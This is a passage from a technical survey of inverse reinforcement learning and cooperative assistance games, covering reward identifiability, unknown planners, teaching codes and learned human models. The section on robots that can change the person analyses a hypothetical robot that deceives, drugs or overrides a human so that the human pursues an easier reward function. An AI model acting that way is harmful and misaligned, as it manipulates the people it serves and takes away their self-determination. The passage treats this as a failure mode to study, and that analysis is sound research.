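| Likes the taste | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Likes being alert | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Likes being alert, dislikes the taste | 3, 4 | −1, 0 | 73% | 27% |

A person who likes the taste and always drinks coffee collects 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 in total. Choosing coffee now is therefore worth 2, and choosing tea now is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. When the person who dislikes the taste is alert, coffee is worth 3 + ½ × 6 = 6 and tea is worth 4 + ½ × 2 = 5. When they are drowsy, coffee is worth −1 + ½ × 6 = 2 and tea is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Coffee is worth 1 more than tea in every case, which gives the 73%.

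These reward functions differ by what researchers call potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and define

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A potential of 4 for being alert and 0 for being drowsy turns the first reward function in the table into the third. Each step adds the potential of the current state and subtracts the discounted potential of the next, so over a lifetime everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. Kang gives a short proof that behaviour stays the same. Shaping raises the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the Boltzmann rule responds only to differences between actions. The proof covers a common variant of the rule, the maximum-entropy model, in which the person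 expects to go on choosing noisily and places some value on doing so. The table's percentages are the same under both versions.

Potential shaping is also the only ambiguity left in this setting. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for the maximum-entropy model. They showed that for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

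$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

The observer can measure $\pi$ but learns nothing about $v$, so the value of $v$ in each state remains free. The observer can infer from behaviour how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that advantage is immediate and how much comes later.

Whether this matters depends on how the robot will use the reward function it infers. If $v$ is 0 everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, here −0.31 for coffee and −1.31 for tea. This reward function does little more than record what the person tends to do, much like the greedy pair. Yet *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies,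 as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. A robot that takes over ordering caffeinated coffee would do well with any reward function in the table. If it switches to decaffeinated coffee, it should order coffee for someone who likes the taste and tea for someone who dislikes it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the result the robot needs, such as the best policy in its own environment. The data are good enough if any two reward functions with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. The test shows a further gap when rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. An outcome that never occurs in the observed environment could then have any reward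 without changing what the person does there.

### Watching the person somewhere else

One remedy, suggested by the last column of the table, is to change the jar and watch again. If the person still drinks coffee 73% of the time when it no longer keeps them alert, they like the taste.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are usually enough to recover the reward function. The formula above applies in each environment, with a different policy and a different unknown value function $v$. Because the reward function is the same in both, the observer can set the two expressions equal and solve for the two value functions. This gives one equation for every combination of state and action, and two unknowns for every state. If the person's actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the reward function is unique apart from a constant added to every reward.

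Changing the discount factor can also distinguish these rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, someone who likes the taste would still choose coffee 73% of the time, because the taste is immediate and so is not discounted. The figure would rise to 86% for someone who likes being alert and to 93% for someone who likes being alert and dislikes the taste.

The condition on the two environments is hard to check as Cao and colleagues stated it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The test puts the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in one matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent rows. With $n$ states, the reward function is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n - 1$. The ordinary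 and decaffeinated jars meet this condition, with a rank of 3.

Rolland and colleagues also found a common case in which no number of environments is enough. Some features of the world, such as the weather, change in ways that depend only on their own past. If the reward function may depend on such a feature, behaviour cannot identify the reward function even up to a constant. The coffee drinker may love sunny days, but their choices don't show this because nothing they do affects the weather. The gap is harmless if the robot cannot affect the weather either, but it would be more serious if the robot could control something the person never could, which is one reason to want a capable machine.

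The method has practical difficulties even when the rank condition is met. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the rewards. The method also requires the reward function to be identical in both settings, which is plausible when one person uses two jars but less so when the observer needs two discount factors. The observer would then probably have to find two people who differ in patience but in nothing else that affects what they want.

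### Letting the learner set the tasks

Amin and Singh considered a learner that can run experiments by choosing the environments in which it observes the agent. They assumed the agent was perfectly optimal rather than noisy. After each experiment, the learner discards every reward function under which the observed behaviour would not have been optimal. If the learner can choose any transition probabilities, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. If it has to pick from a fixed list of environments, the simple strategy of always choosing the most informative one comes close to the best possible.

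Their follow-up with Nan Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the logarithm arises. A person faces a series of tasks, each with its own known reward. The person also has an unknown reward function $\theta$, the same in every task, that covers lasting concerns such as health or courtesy to other drivers. In each state, the person either stays or moves to a reference state whose reward is 0. The learner adds a known bonus $b$ for staying. If the person stays, $\theta$ in that state must be at least $-b$, and if they leave, at most $-b$. Each task halves the range of possible values in every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, ten tasks fix all the rewards to within about 0.001.

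Few household robots could arrange their tasks in this way, so the paper also considers tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen to cause the most mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person corrects it only if it falls short by more than $\epsilon$. The candidate rewards that remain lie inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the $d$ unknown rewards. The learner acts on the candidate at the centre, so each correction lets it discard about half of the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the rest. It makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, however long the series continues.

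This guarantee is closer to what a helper needs than full identification. If every task is the same, the learner may never find out what the person wants in other tasks, but after one correction it can copy them and make no more mistakes. The guarantee depends on the person noticing when something has gone wrong. The paper responds that a shortfall the person doesn't notice should arguably not count as a mistake. This is a normative assumption, and it is questionable when, for example, coffee makes someone sleep badly but they have never made the connection.

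### Fixing part of the reward in advance

An observer with only one environment can remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming something about the reward function. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 model of how a bus company decides when to replace engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine.

If the anchor is tea, with a reward of 0 in both states, the observer can reconstruct everything else in three steps, which Kang sets out for the maximum-entropy model. First, the ratio of the choice probabilities shows that coffee is worth 1 more than tea. Second, because the reward for tea is 0, the value $V$ of being in either state satisfies $V = ½V - \log 0.27$, so $V$ is about 2.63. Third, subtracting the discounted future value, 1.31, from the total value of coffee, 2.31, leaves an immediate reward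 of 1, so the observer concludes that the person likes the taste.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the environment stays the same. The anchor gives a unique answer, and a false anchor does no harm until the environment changes. But the person may dislike the taste of coffee and drink it to stay alert, in which case drinking tea while alert is worth 4, not 0. The anchor is then false, and no data from the original jar would show it. A robot that relied on the anchor and served decaffeinated coffee would reduce the person's reward by one unit per drink.

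Recent work has combined the two fields' methods and widened the choice of anchors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the equivalence of the two fields' models and uses a normalisation to select one reward function. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state under any fixed reference policy is enough to do this. A single anchor action is one case, and an average of zero over all actions is another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the option of taking the averages from separate data on how people in each state actually fared. This is more promising for a helper than declaring tea to be worth nothing, because it relies on a measurement rather than a convention. A reliable measure of how good each moment is for the person would supply the one number per state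 that behaviour leaves out, but only if the planner is known.

Another option is to assume that rewards depend on the state alone. This selects the second explanation in the table, in which the coffee drinker likes being alert and has no opinion about the taste. The earlier prior gave a different explanation, though both priors look reasonable. Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function against a classifier that separates expert behaviour from imitation, uses the state-only assumption to separate reward from potential. Kang shows that it succeeds only if the true reward depends on the state alone, each action has a deterministic outcome, the states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

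Some priors concern the form of the reward function instead of particular values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied people whose wants change over time, which worsens the ambiguity because it arises anew at every step. Their sparsity prior favours the reward function that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward function can explain the behaviour before starting another. It is fast and always finds the smallest possible number of changes.

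One test of the algorithm used a simulated agent in a grid of 25 squares, whose wants changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but only 1.1 on average with 200,000 runs. When data are scarce, the estimate depends more on the prior, which favors few changes, so a person whose wants change often would look more constant than they are.

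Their second prior is that the reward at every step combines the same few features, such as being at home or being near water. A table of the rewards at each step then has low rank. The reward functions learned this way carried over well to new grids with barriers or sticky squares, where they produced behaviour closer to that of the true reward function than two earlier methods did. If the person also cares about something else, the learner has to attribute its effects to those few features.

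Knowing the features in advance also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The guarantee still holds if this model of the reward is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the person wants. The error measure is also fairly insensitive to changes in the reward that barely affect behaviour.

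Simplicity is useful in these methods because the planner is fixed, although it did not help in choosing between planner-reward pairs. A learner cannot make the reward function trivial by moving all the complexity into the planner, so a preference for few changes or few features affects which reward function it infers. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's hope that simplicity would become useful again once normative assumptions had ruled out some of the candidates.

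### A known planner that is inconsistent over time

Nearly all of these results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People seem to discount more steeply over short delays than long ones. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied what an observer can learn from such people when it knows exactly how they discount.

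Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its size. At the outset, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the plan looks better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

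Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan. A naïve person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate built a noisy, Boltzmann-style planner for each type. For the naïve and sophisticated planners, they proved that behaviour identifies the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping.

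A problem arises when a robot uses the result to choose what would be best for the person under consistent, exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, every reward function has an alternative that predicts the same behaviour but has a different best policy. The only exception is when the robot's discount factor matches the person's own discounting over the first step, and even then the problem returns in some environments. For example, all three explanations fit the coffee drinker's behaviour at $\gamma = ½$, but a robot planning for them at $\gamma = 0.2$ would serve coffee to a person who likes the taste and tea to one who dislikes it.

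A robot could avoid this problem by adopting the person's discounting along with their reward function, but it would then also take out the gym membership and go home instead of using it. Whether that helps the person depends on which of their conflicting preferences should take priority, and knowing their planner does not settle that. The theorems cover only a single environment, so they don't show how much observing the person in other environments would help.

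### When the planner is unknown

Observing the person in more environments resolves most of the ambiguity that remains once the planner is fixed, but not the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where the planner is unknown. Suppose the coffee drinker chooses decaffeinated coffee only 27% of the time. An observer who assumes they follow the Boltzmann rule concludes that they dislike the taste. But they may like the taste and be put off by the label, in which case they choose well from one jar and badly from the other.

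The same argument works for any number of environments. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ be the policies that the person follows in environments $E_1, \dots, E_n$, and choose any reward function $R$. A planner that returns $\pi_i$ in $E_i$ for every reward function fits every observation when paired with $R$. Cao and colleagues could derive two expressions for the reward and set them equal only because the same planner, with the same known $\beta$, produced both policies.

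It is reasonable to require a single planner that works by the same rule everywhere, since a person presumably does not have a new way of thinking for every jar. This requirement excludes the planner above but not the reversed one. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit the person's behaviour, then so do $-p$ and $-R$, in every environment. An observer who has used two environments to recover $R$ up to a constant has therefore also recovered $-R$ for someone who prefers whatever is worse for them. The observer excludes this person only by deciding, before seeing any data, to use $p$ and not $-p$.

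The planner's other settings raise the same question. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because choices do not reveal it without further assumptions. They also fix $\beta$ by convention, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ would leave behaviour unchanged. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that no realistic model of how wants lead to behaviour will be completely accurate.

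Repeated IRL comes closest to testing the planner, because the learner offers the person a known bonus. Someone who always chose what was worse for them would turn the bonus down. The learner could notice this only because it already knew that the person wanted the bonus, and it did not learn that by watching them.

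## The case that cooperation resolves the ambiguity

In most IRL research, the person acts as they would if nobody were learning from them. Someone who wants help can instead choose actions that make their goal clear. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives the example of a cook who wants tomato soup and works with a robot that knows only that the dish is either soup or a sandwich. Both dishes need meat and bread, so starting with bread would tell the robot very little, while starting with tomatoes would show it at once that the cook wants soup.

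The case for CIRL is that people who want help have a reason to start with the tomatoes, and a robot that expects this can learn more from one action than a passive observer learns from several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where the employer has to design incentives because the employee has other desires. The robot in a CIRL game has no other desires, so its only obstacle is a lack of information.

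### Reducing two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies looks extremely hard because the human has to consider what the robot will conclude from each action, and the robot has to consider what the human expected it to conclude. Known algorithms for general cooperative games, where each player may hold private information, take doubly exponential time.

CIRL games are easier because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule $\delta$, which lists one action for each possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action listed for the true $\theta$. In the kitchen, the rule might be "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich".

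The coordinator is then a single decision-maker uncertain about one hidden fact. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which standard algorithms exist. By Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a reward parameter.

After each human action $a^H$, the coordinator updates the probability $b(\theta)$ of each reward parameter by keeping only those for which the rule prescribes that action:

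$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbf{1}\big[\delta(\theta) = a^H\big]\; b(\theta)$$

It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision. It is simple to update because the coordinator chose the rule $\delta$ and so knows exactly what the human would have done under every $\theta$.

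### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper's main example is a game with two moves. The human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at the start every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The paper illustrates how the robot learns with a simple policy in which the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. A robot that knows this policy and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. Theorem 2 states that once the robot has no more chances to learn, its best policy is to act as though $\theta$ equalled the mean of its belief. At $\theta = ⅙$, 90 staples are worth 90 × ⅚ = 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot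 makes 90 staples.

An expert demonstrator takes the best action for the current move and ignores how the robot will respond. Such a person makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below ½, and one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly ½. IRL assumes this behaviour, and a robot that expects it will respond to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

For a human with $\theta = 0.49$, expert demonstration is a mistake. Two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples another 45.9, or 46.92 in total. One of each is worth 1, but the robot's reply is worth 50, so the total is 51. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains about 4 on the second. More generally, the two choices are equally good when

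$$2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 1 + 50, \qquad \text{that is, when } \theta = \tfrac{41}{92}$$

By symmetry, the human should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's replies are still its best ones against this new policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing alone.

Theorem 3 states that in some games, a human's best response to an IRL robot is not an expert demonstration. The gain from teaching can be small, however. In this game, teaching raises the average total over all values of $\theta$ only from 69 to about 69.3, because few people are close enough to indifferent for teaching to matter.

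Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a larger task with simulated humans. The human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and then the robot started from a random square and moved by itself. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, which measured how close the square was to known points. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and compared two ways of demonstrating each set to a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL.

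The expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The instructive demonstration was a path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up each feature along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect from a person with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the importance of teaching relative to collecting reward. In the paper's illustration, this path visited both of the good areas. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret with 3 features and with 10, and the robot's inferred rewards were closer to the true ones.

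A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, where the robot expected some noise in the human's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different values of $\theta$ predict exactly the same path, so the human cannot signal which one is true.

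The simulated teacher chose its path using the robot's learning rule. The experiment therefore shows how much a teacher that knows this rule can achieve, but not whether people would teach this way.

### What the robot has to know already

Someone else might make two staples when $\theta$ is above ⅔ and two paperclips when it is below ⅓. They would be acting against their own interests, making staples when they would much rather have paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss this example, which applies Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result to the 2016 game, with this person as the reversed planner. Because the human always makes two items, replacing $\theta$ with $1-\theta$ reverses the order in which they rank the three options.

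The robot sees two staples and has to decide what to make:

| Assumption about the human | Mean $\theta$ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues reward | ⅙ | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| Minimises reward | ⅚ | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| Either, at even odds | ½ | 45 | 50 | 45 |

At even odds, the robot does best to make 50 of each, which earns a reward of 50. It would have earned 75 if it had known the human's policy. A longer learning phase would not help, because no action can change the odds between the two people. For every $\theta$ under which the first would act as observed, the second would act the same way under $1-\theta$. Better teaching would not help either, because the teaching equilibrium also has a mirror image, in which the person makes two staples when $\theta$ is above 51/92.

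A CIRL game by definition rewards the human for a good outcome, and an optimal pair of policies maximises that reward, so the minimiser is not a legitimate player. Ruling it out is sensible, but this assumes something about the planner before the robot has seen any behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe many IRL algorithms as best responses to different fixed human policies. Cooperation replaces those policies with a more informative one, but the robot can learn from that policy only by assuming how the human's actions depend on $\theta$.

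### Agreeing on a code

A robot may misread two staples even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose that both players treat two staples as a request for paperclips. A human with $\theta = 0.9$ who makes two staples gets 0.2 from them and 81 from the robot's 90 paperclips, for a total of 81.2. If the same human made two paperclips, the robot would respond with staples and the total would be only 10.8. Neither player gains by abandoning the reversed code alone. The usual code would give a total of 82.8, just 1.6 more.

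*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same problem with a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours seems natural, but a pair who both expected the opposite would do equally well. The coordinator in the 2016 proof avoids the problem by instructing both players, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would settle on a code.

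Fisac and colleagues drew on psychological research on teaching, which suggests that people choose examples with the learner's likely interpretation in mind, and that learners take this into account. In their model, the human is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's belief.

They call such a human pedagogic. A pragmatic robot expects the human to be pedagogic and interprets both actions and deliberate inaction accordingly. In one example, the robot initially believes that the human wants salad. When the human waits instead of adding spinach, the robot concludes that the dish must be soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

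In simulations with four recipes and $\beta = 5$, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human acted as an expert and the robot used ordinary IRL. At $\beta = 1$, where the human's choices are very noisy, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated humans followed the model that the robot assumed, so these results show how much a shared code helps once both sides have it. The authors expect that real people would settle on whichever code is most salient, such as matching colours, but leave building this into the robot to future work.

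Malik and colleagues made these games much faster to solve. In the older method, the coordinator has to search every possible decision rule, and 3 human actions and 6 recipes give $3^6 = 729$ of them. But if the human knows $\theta$ and can foresee the robot's replies, the algorithm can compute the value of each human action directly. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

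The same change allowed them to drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Their algorithm requires only that the human's choice probabilities be a known function of the values of the available actions. The Boltzmann rule satisfies this condition, but so does always picking the lowest-valued action. If programmers specified that second rule, the algorithm would compute the best reply to a human who follows it. The method therefore handles many more models of the human than before, but programmers still have to choose one.

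The effect of giving a robot the wrong model of human behavior depends on how the model is wrong. Malik and colleagues trained robots to expect either a rational or a Boltzmann-rational human, then varied how the simulated human actually behaved. When the human taught the robot, the two made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human was noisy. When the human did not teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and 40% if the human was noisy. This is good evidence that teaching protects against moderate errors about how noisy a person is. It is less certain that people do teach, though a small pilot study, reported as very preliminary, found encouraging signs that they do.

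The most recent work on pragmatic robots shows both what they gain and what they risk. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac return to their block-building task at a point where two blocks are in place and the human and robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who wants A must put a block at the side, while someone who wants B and ignores the robot is equally likely to do either. If the robot's initial probability for A is $b$ and it sees a block placed at the side, Bayes' theorem gives

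$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Starting from $b = ¼$, the robot's probability that the person wants A rises only to 0.4, so it completes shape B. It would also build B if the person put the block on top. Whenever $b$ is below ⅓, a person who wants A cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes they are.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a teacher who wanted B would have put the block on top, which nobody who wanted A would do. It therefore infers from a block at the side that the teacher wants A. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for every game in which the human can signal each goal without losing any reward. The computation is no harder than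 it would be if the robot knew the goal.

But someone who wants B and has never thought about how the robot learns will put the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then confidently build A. A literal robot with $b = ¼$ would have built B. The paper acknowledges that earlier research criticised pragmatic robots for this sensitivity to assumptions, but argues that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is an advantage for people who know the code or can discover it, but others may find the robot more responsive to signals they did not mean to send.

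### When the robot can change the person

All of these examples treat $\theta$ as fixed, but a capable robot might influence what a person pursues. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that the model makes two false assumptions: that people know their own values, and that they are either perfectly rational or noisy in one specific way. He imagines a game in which the robot moves first and may take a manipulative action, such as deceiving or drugging the human. The goal the human pursues from then on depends on whether the robot takes that action.

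Even if the robot can perfectly predict how the human will behave with and without the drug, it still has to interpret that behaviour. It might treat the original goal as real and the drugged behaviour as a mistake, but that requires a normative assumption about which actions count as manipulation. A robot that could already recognise its own manipulative actions would not have had this problem. Or it might conclude that the human has a compound goal of pursuing one thing if drugged and another if not. The robot would then drug the human whenever the drugged goal was easier to satisfy. Formally, it would only be learning about a fixed $\theta$, but in practice it would be choosing what the human wants.

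One reader replied that the CIRL game may be unable to represent manipulation, because the shared state does not include the human's internal state. That seems right for the 2016 model. A designer who wants the robot to avoid manipulation therefore has to extend the game and make an assumption about which of the human's possible selves the robot should serve. A preference for simple explanations could make matters worse, since someone under the influence of heroin is easier to describe as seeking opioids than as a person with ordinary wants.

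Armstrong and Mindermann work through a similar case in an appendix to their 2018 paper. The robot can leave a person alone to pursue their true reward function $\dot R$, or it can override them, so that they perfectly pursue some other reward function $R^a$ of the robot's choosing. The robot gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the idea that an overridden person really does want $R^a$. If the person is rational when left alone, the robot expects to gain by overriding them whenever

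$$\varepsilon\, V^{*}_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V_{\dot R}^{\pi^a} \;>\; V^{*}_{\dot R}$$

where $\pi^a$ is the best policy for $R^a$. Suppose that a life of 100 steps can bring a reward of at most 1 per step, but that the person's true wants are hard to satisfy and the best they can achieve is 10. The robot picks an $R^a$ that is easy to satisfy completely, for a total of 100, and that costs the person little by their original standard, leaving them with 9.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, overriding has an expected value of 1 + 9.405, or about 10.4. The robot therefore overrides the person despite being 99% sure that they do not want what it makes them pursue.

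Removing that last 1% of doubt is not enough to protect someone who makes mistakes. A robot that knows $\dot R$ for certain can still increase the person's reward by turning them into a perfect maximiser of $\dot R$. The appendix defines overriding as putting a person in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret. Since the definition has no natural default, even failing to make someone fully rational counts as overriding them. According to the appendix, the main gap is the lack of any concept of mental integrity or self-determination. A reward function that put enough value on being left alone would make overriding unattractive, but the robot would have to learn about that value from behaviour too, which again requires assumptions.

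### Where recent systems get their model of the person

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. They fixed a model of the human, then trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next action, and searches ahead using these predictions.

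They compared eight models of the human. Two of them were trained to pursue reward, one with added randomness to approximate the Boltzmann rule. Three imitated recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning ahead. The table shows the two reward-based models and the most accurate model of each other kind:

| Model of the human | Error in predicting real players' actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
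|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The roughly Boltzmann-rational model was the worst predictor of real players and built far faster than they did. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combined imitation with planning. The assistant they trained with it built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper built about 3%.

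Real people also tested the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others. This is the strongest evidence so far that a robot can learn a real person's goal by cooperating with them.

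The researchers learned their model of the human from recordings of five people over 18 sessions. They gave each player a transparent blueprint of the house to build, so they knew the players' goals as well as their actions. When researchers know both, they can learn how people choose actions to reach a goal, and the theorem about unknown planners doesn't prevent this. But they don't already know what a person wants from life. Using a planner learned from assigned tasks to infer people's own goals requires assuming that people pursue both kinds of goal in the same way, with the same kinds of mistakes.

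In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game, the assistant has no model of the human. It keeps a separate record for each human action and learns from experience which response earns the most reward. If pressing the blue button means "bring the red object", the assistant learns this by bringing the wrong object a few times. It needs to know only its own actions and the reward that follows each, but the guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm from the paper.

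An agreed code still speeds up the learning. If the players start with a shared dictionary that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the total shortfall from the achievable benchmark over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, rather than $T^{3/4}$ without one. Reducing the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds with the dictionary, compared with 10,000 times as many without it. Both results depend on the assistant seeing the reward after every round.

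Most assistants have no such signal, so their designers have to supply a model of the user. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) states this need explicitly for a construction task in which the human and the robot each have a private target. The robot doesn't know the human's target or how the human makes decisions, so it can update its belief about the target only with a model of how the human would act and speak for each possible target.

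For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play a person with a given task, perhaps after further training on real conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), role-playing language models are already the dominant kind of simulated user in training. The most widely adopted version needs no human data, only instructions that describe a user and an intent and may add advice such as not to be too detailed. Other versions take the opening message from a real conversation or give the simulated user a trait such as impatience. In every version, the designer chooses the goal and the language model determines how a person with that goal would behave. This spreads the assumptions about the planner across the prompt and the model's training, where they are much harder to examine than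 a single number such as $\beta$.

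## The case that human affect supplies the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can infer one another's preferences only because they share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If so, researchers could try to identify those assumptions and build them into a robot.

People rely on feelings whenever they interpret someone else, so affect is an obvious place to look for the missing assumptions. Several researchers have proposed using it, but they differ on what it should restrict: what a person can want, which of a person's actions count as mistakes, or what a sign of feeling is evidence of.

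### What people can want

In "Less Is More", a psychology task for young children, a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receives whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, and so end up with two. An observer who took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala (2016) uses this example in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* to argue that a person's values cannot simply be whatever their choices reveal. The researchers did not report how the children felt about failing repeatedly, but Sotala presumes that they were not happy.

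Sotala's own definition starts from the difference between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, the reward it can expect from here on. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but no animal can observe its own lifetime fitness, so it has to learn from rewards that it can feel, such as the pleasure of eating. The best reward function for a species is the one whose owners do best on average:

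$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[F(h_{r,e})\big]$$

Here $h_{r,e}$ is the life of an animal with reward function $r$ in environment $e$, and $F$ is the fitness that results.

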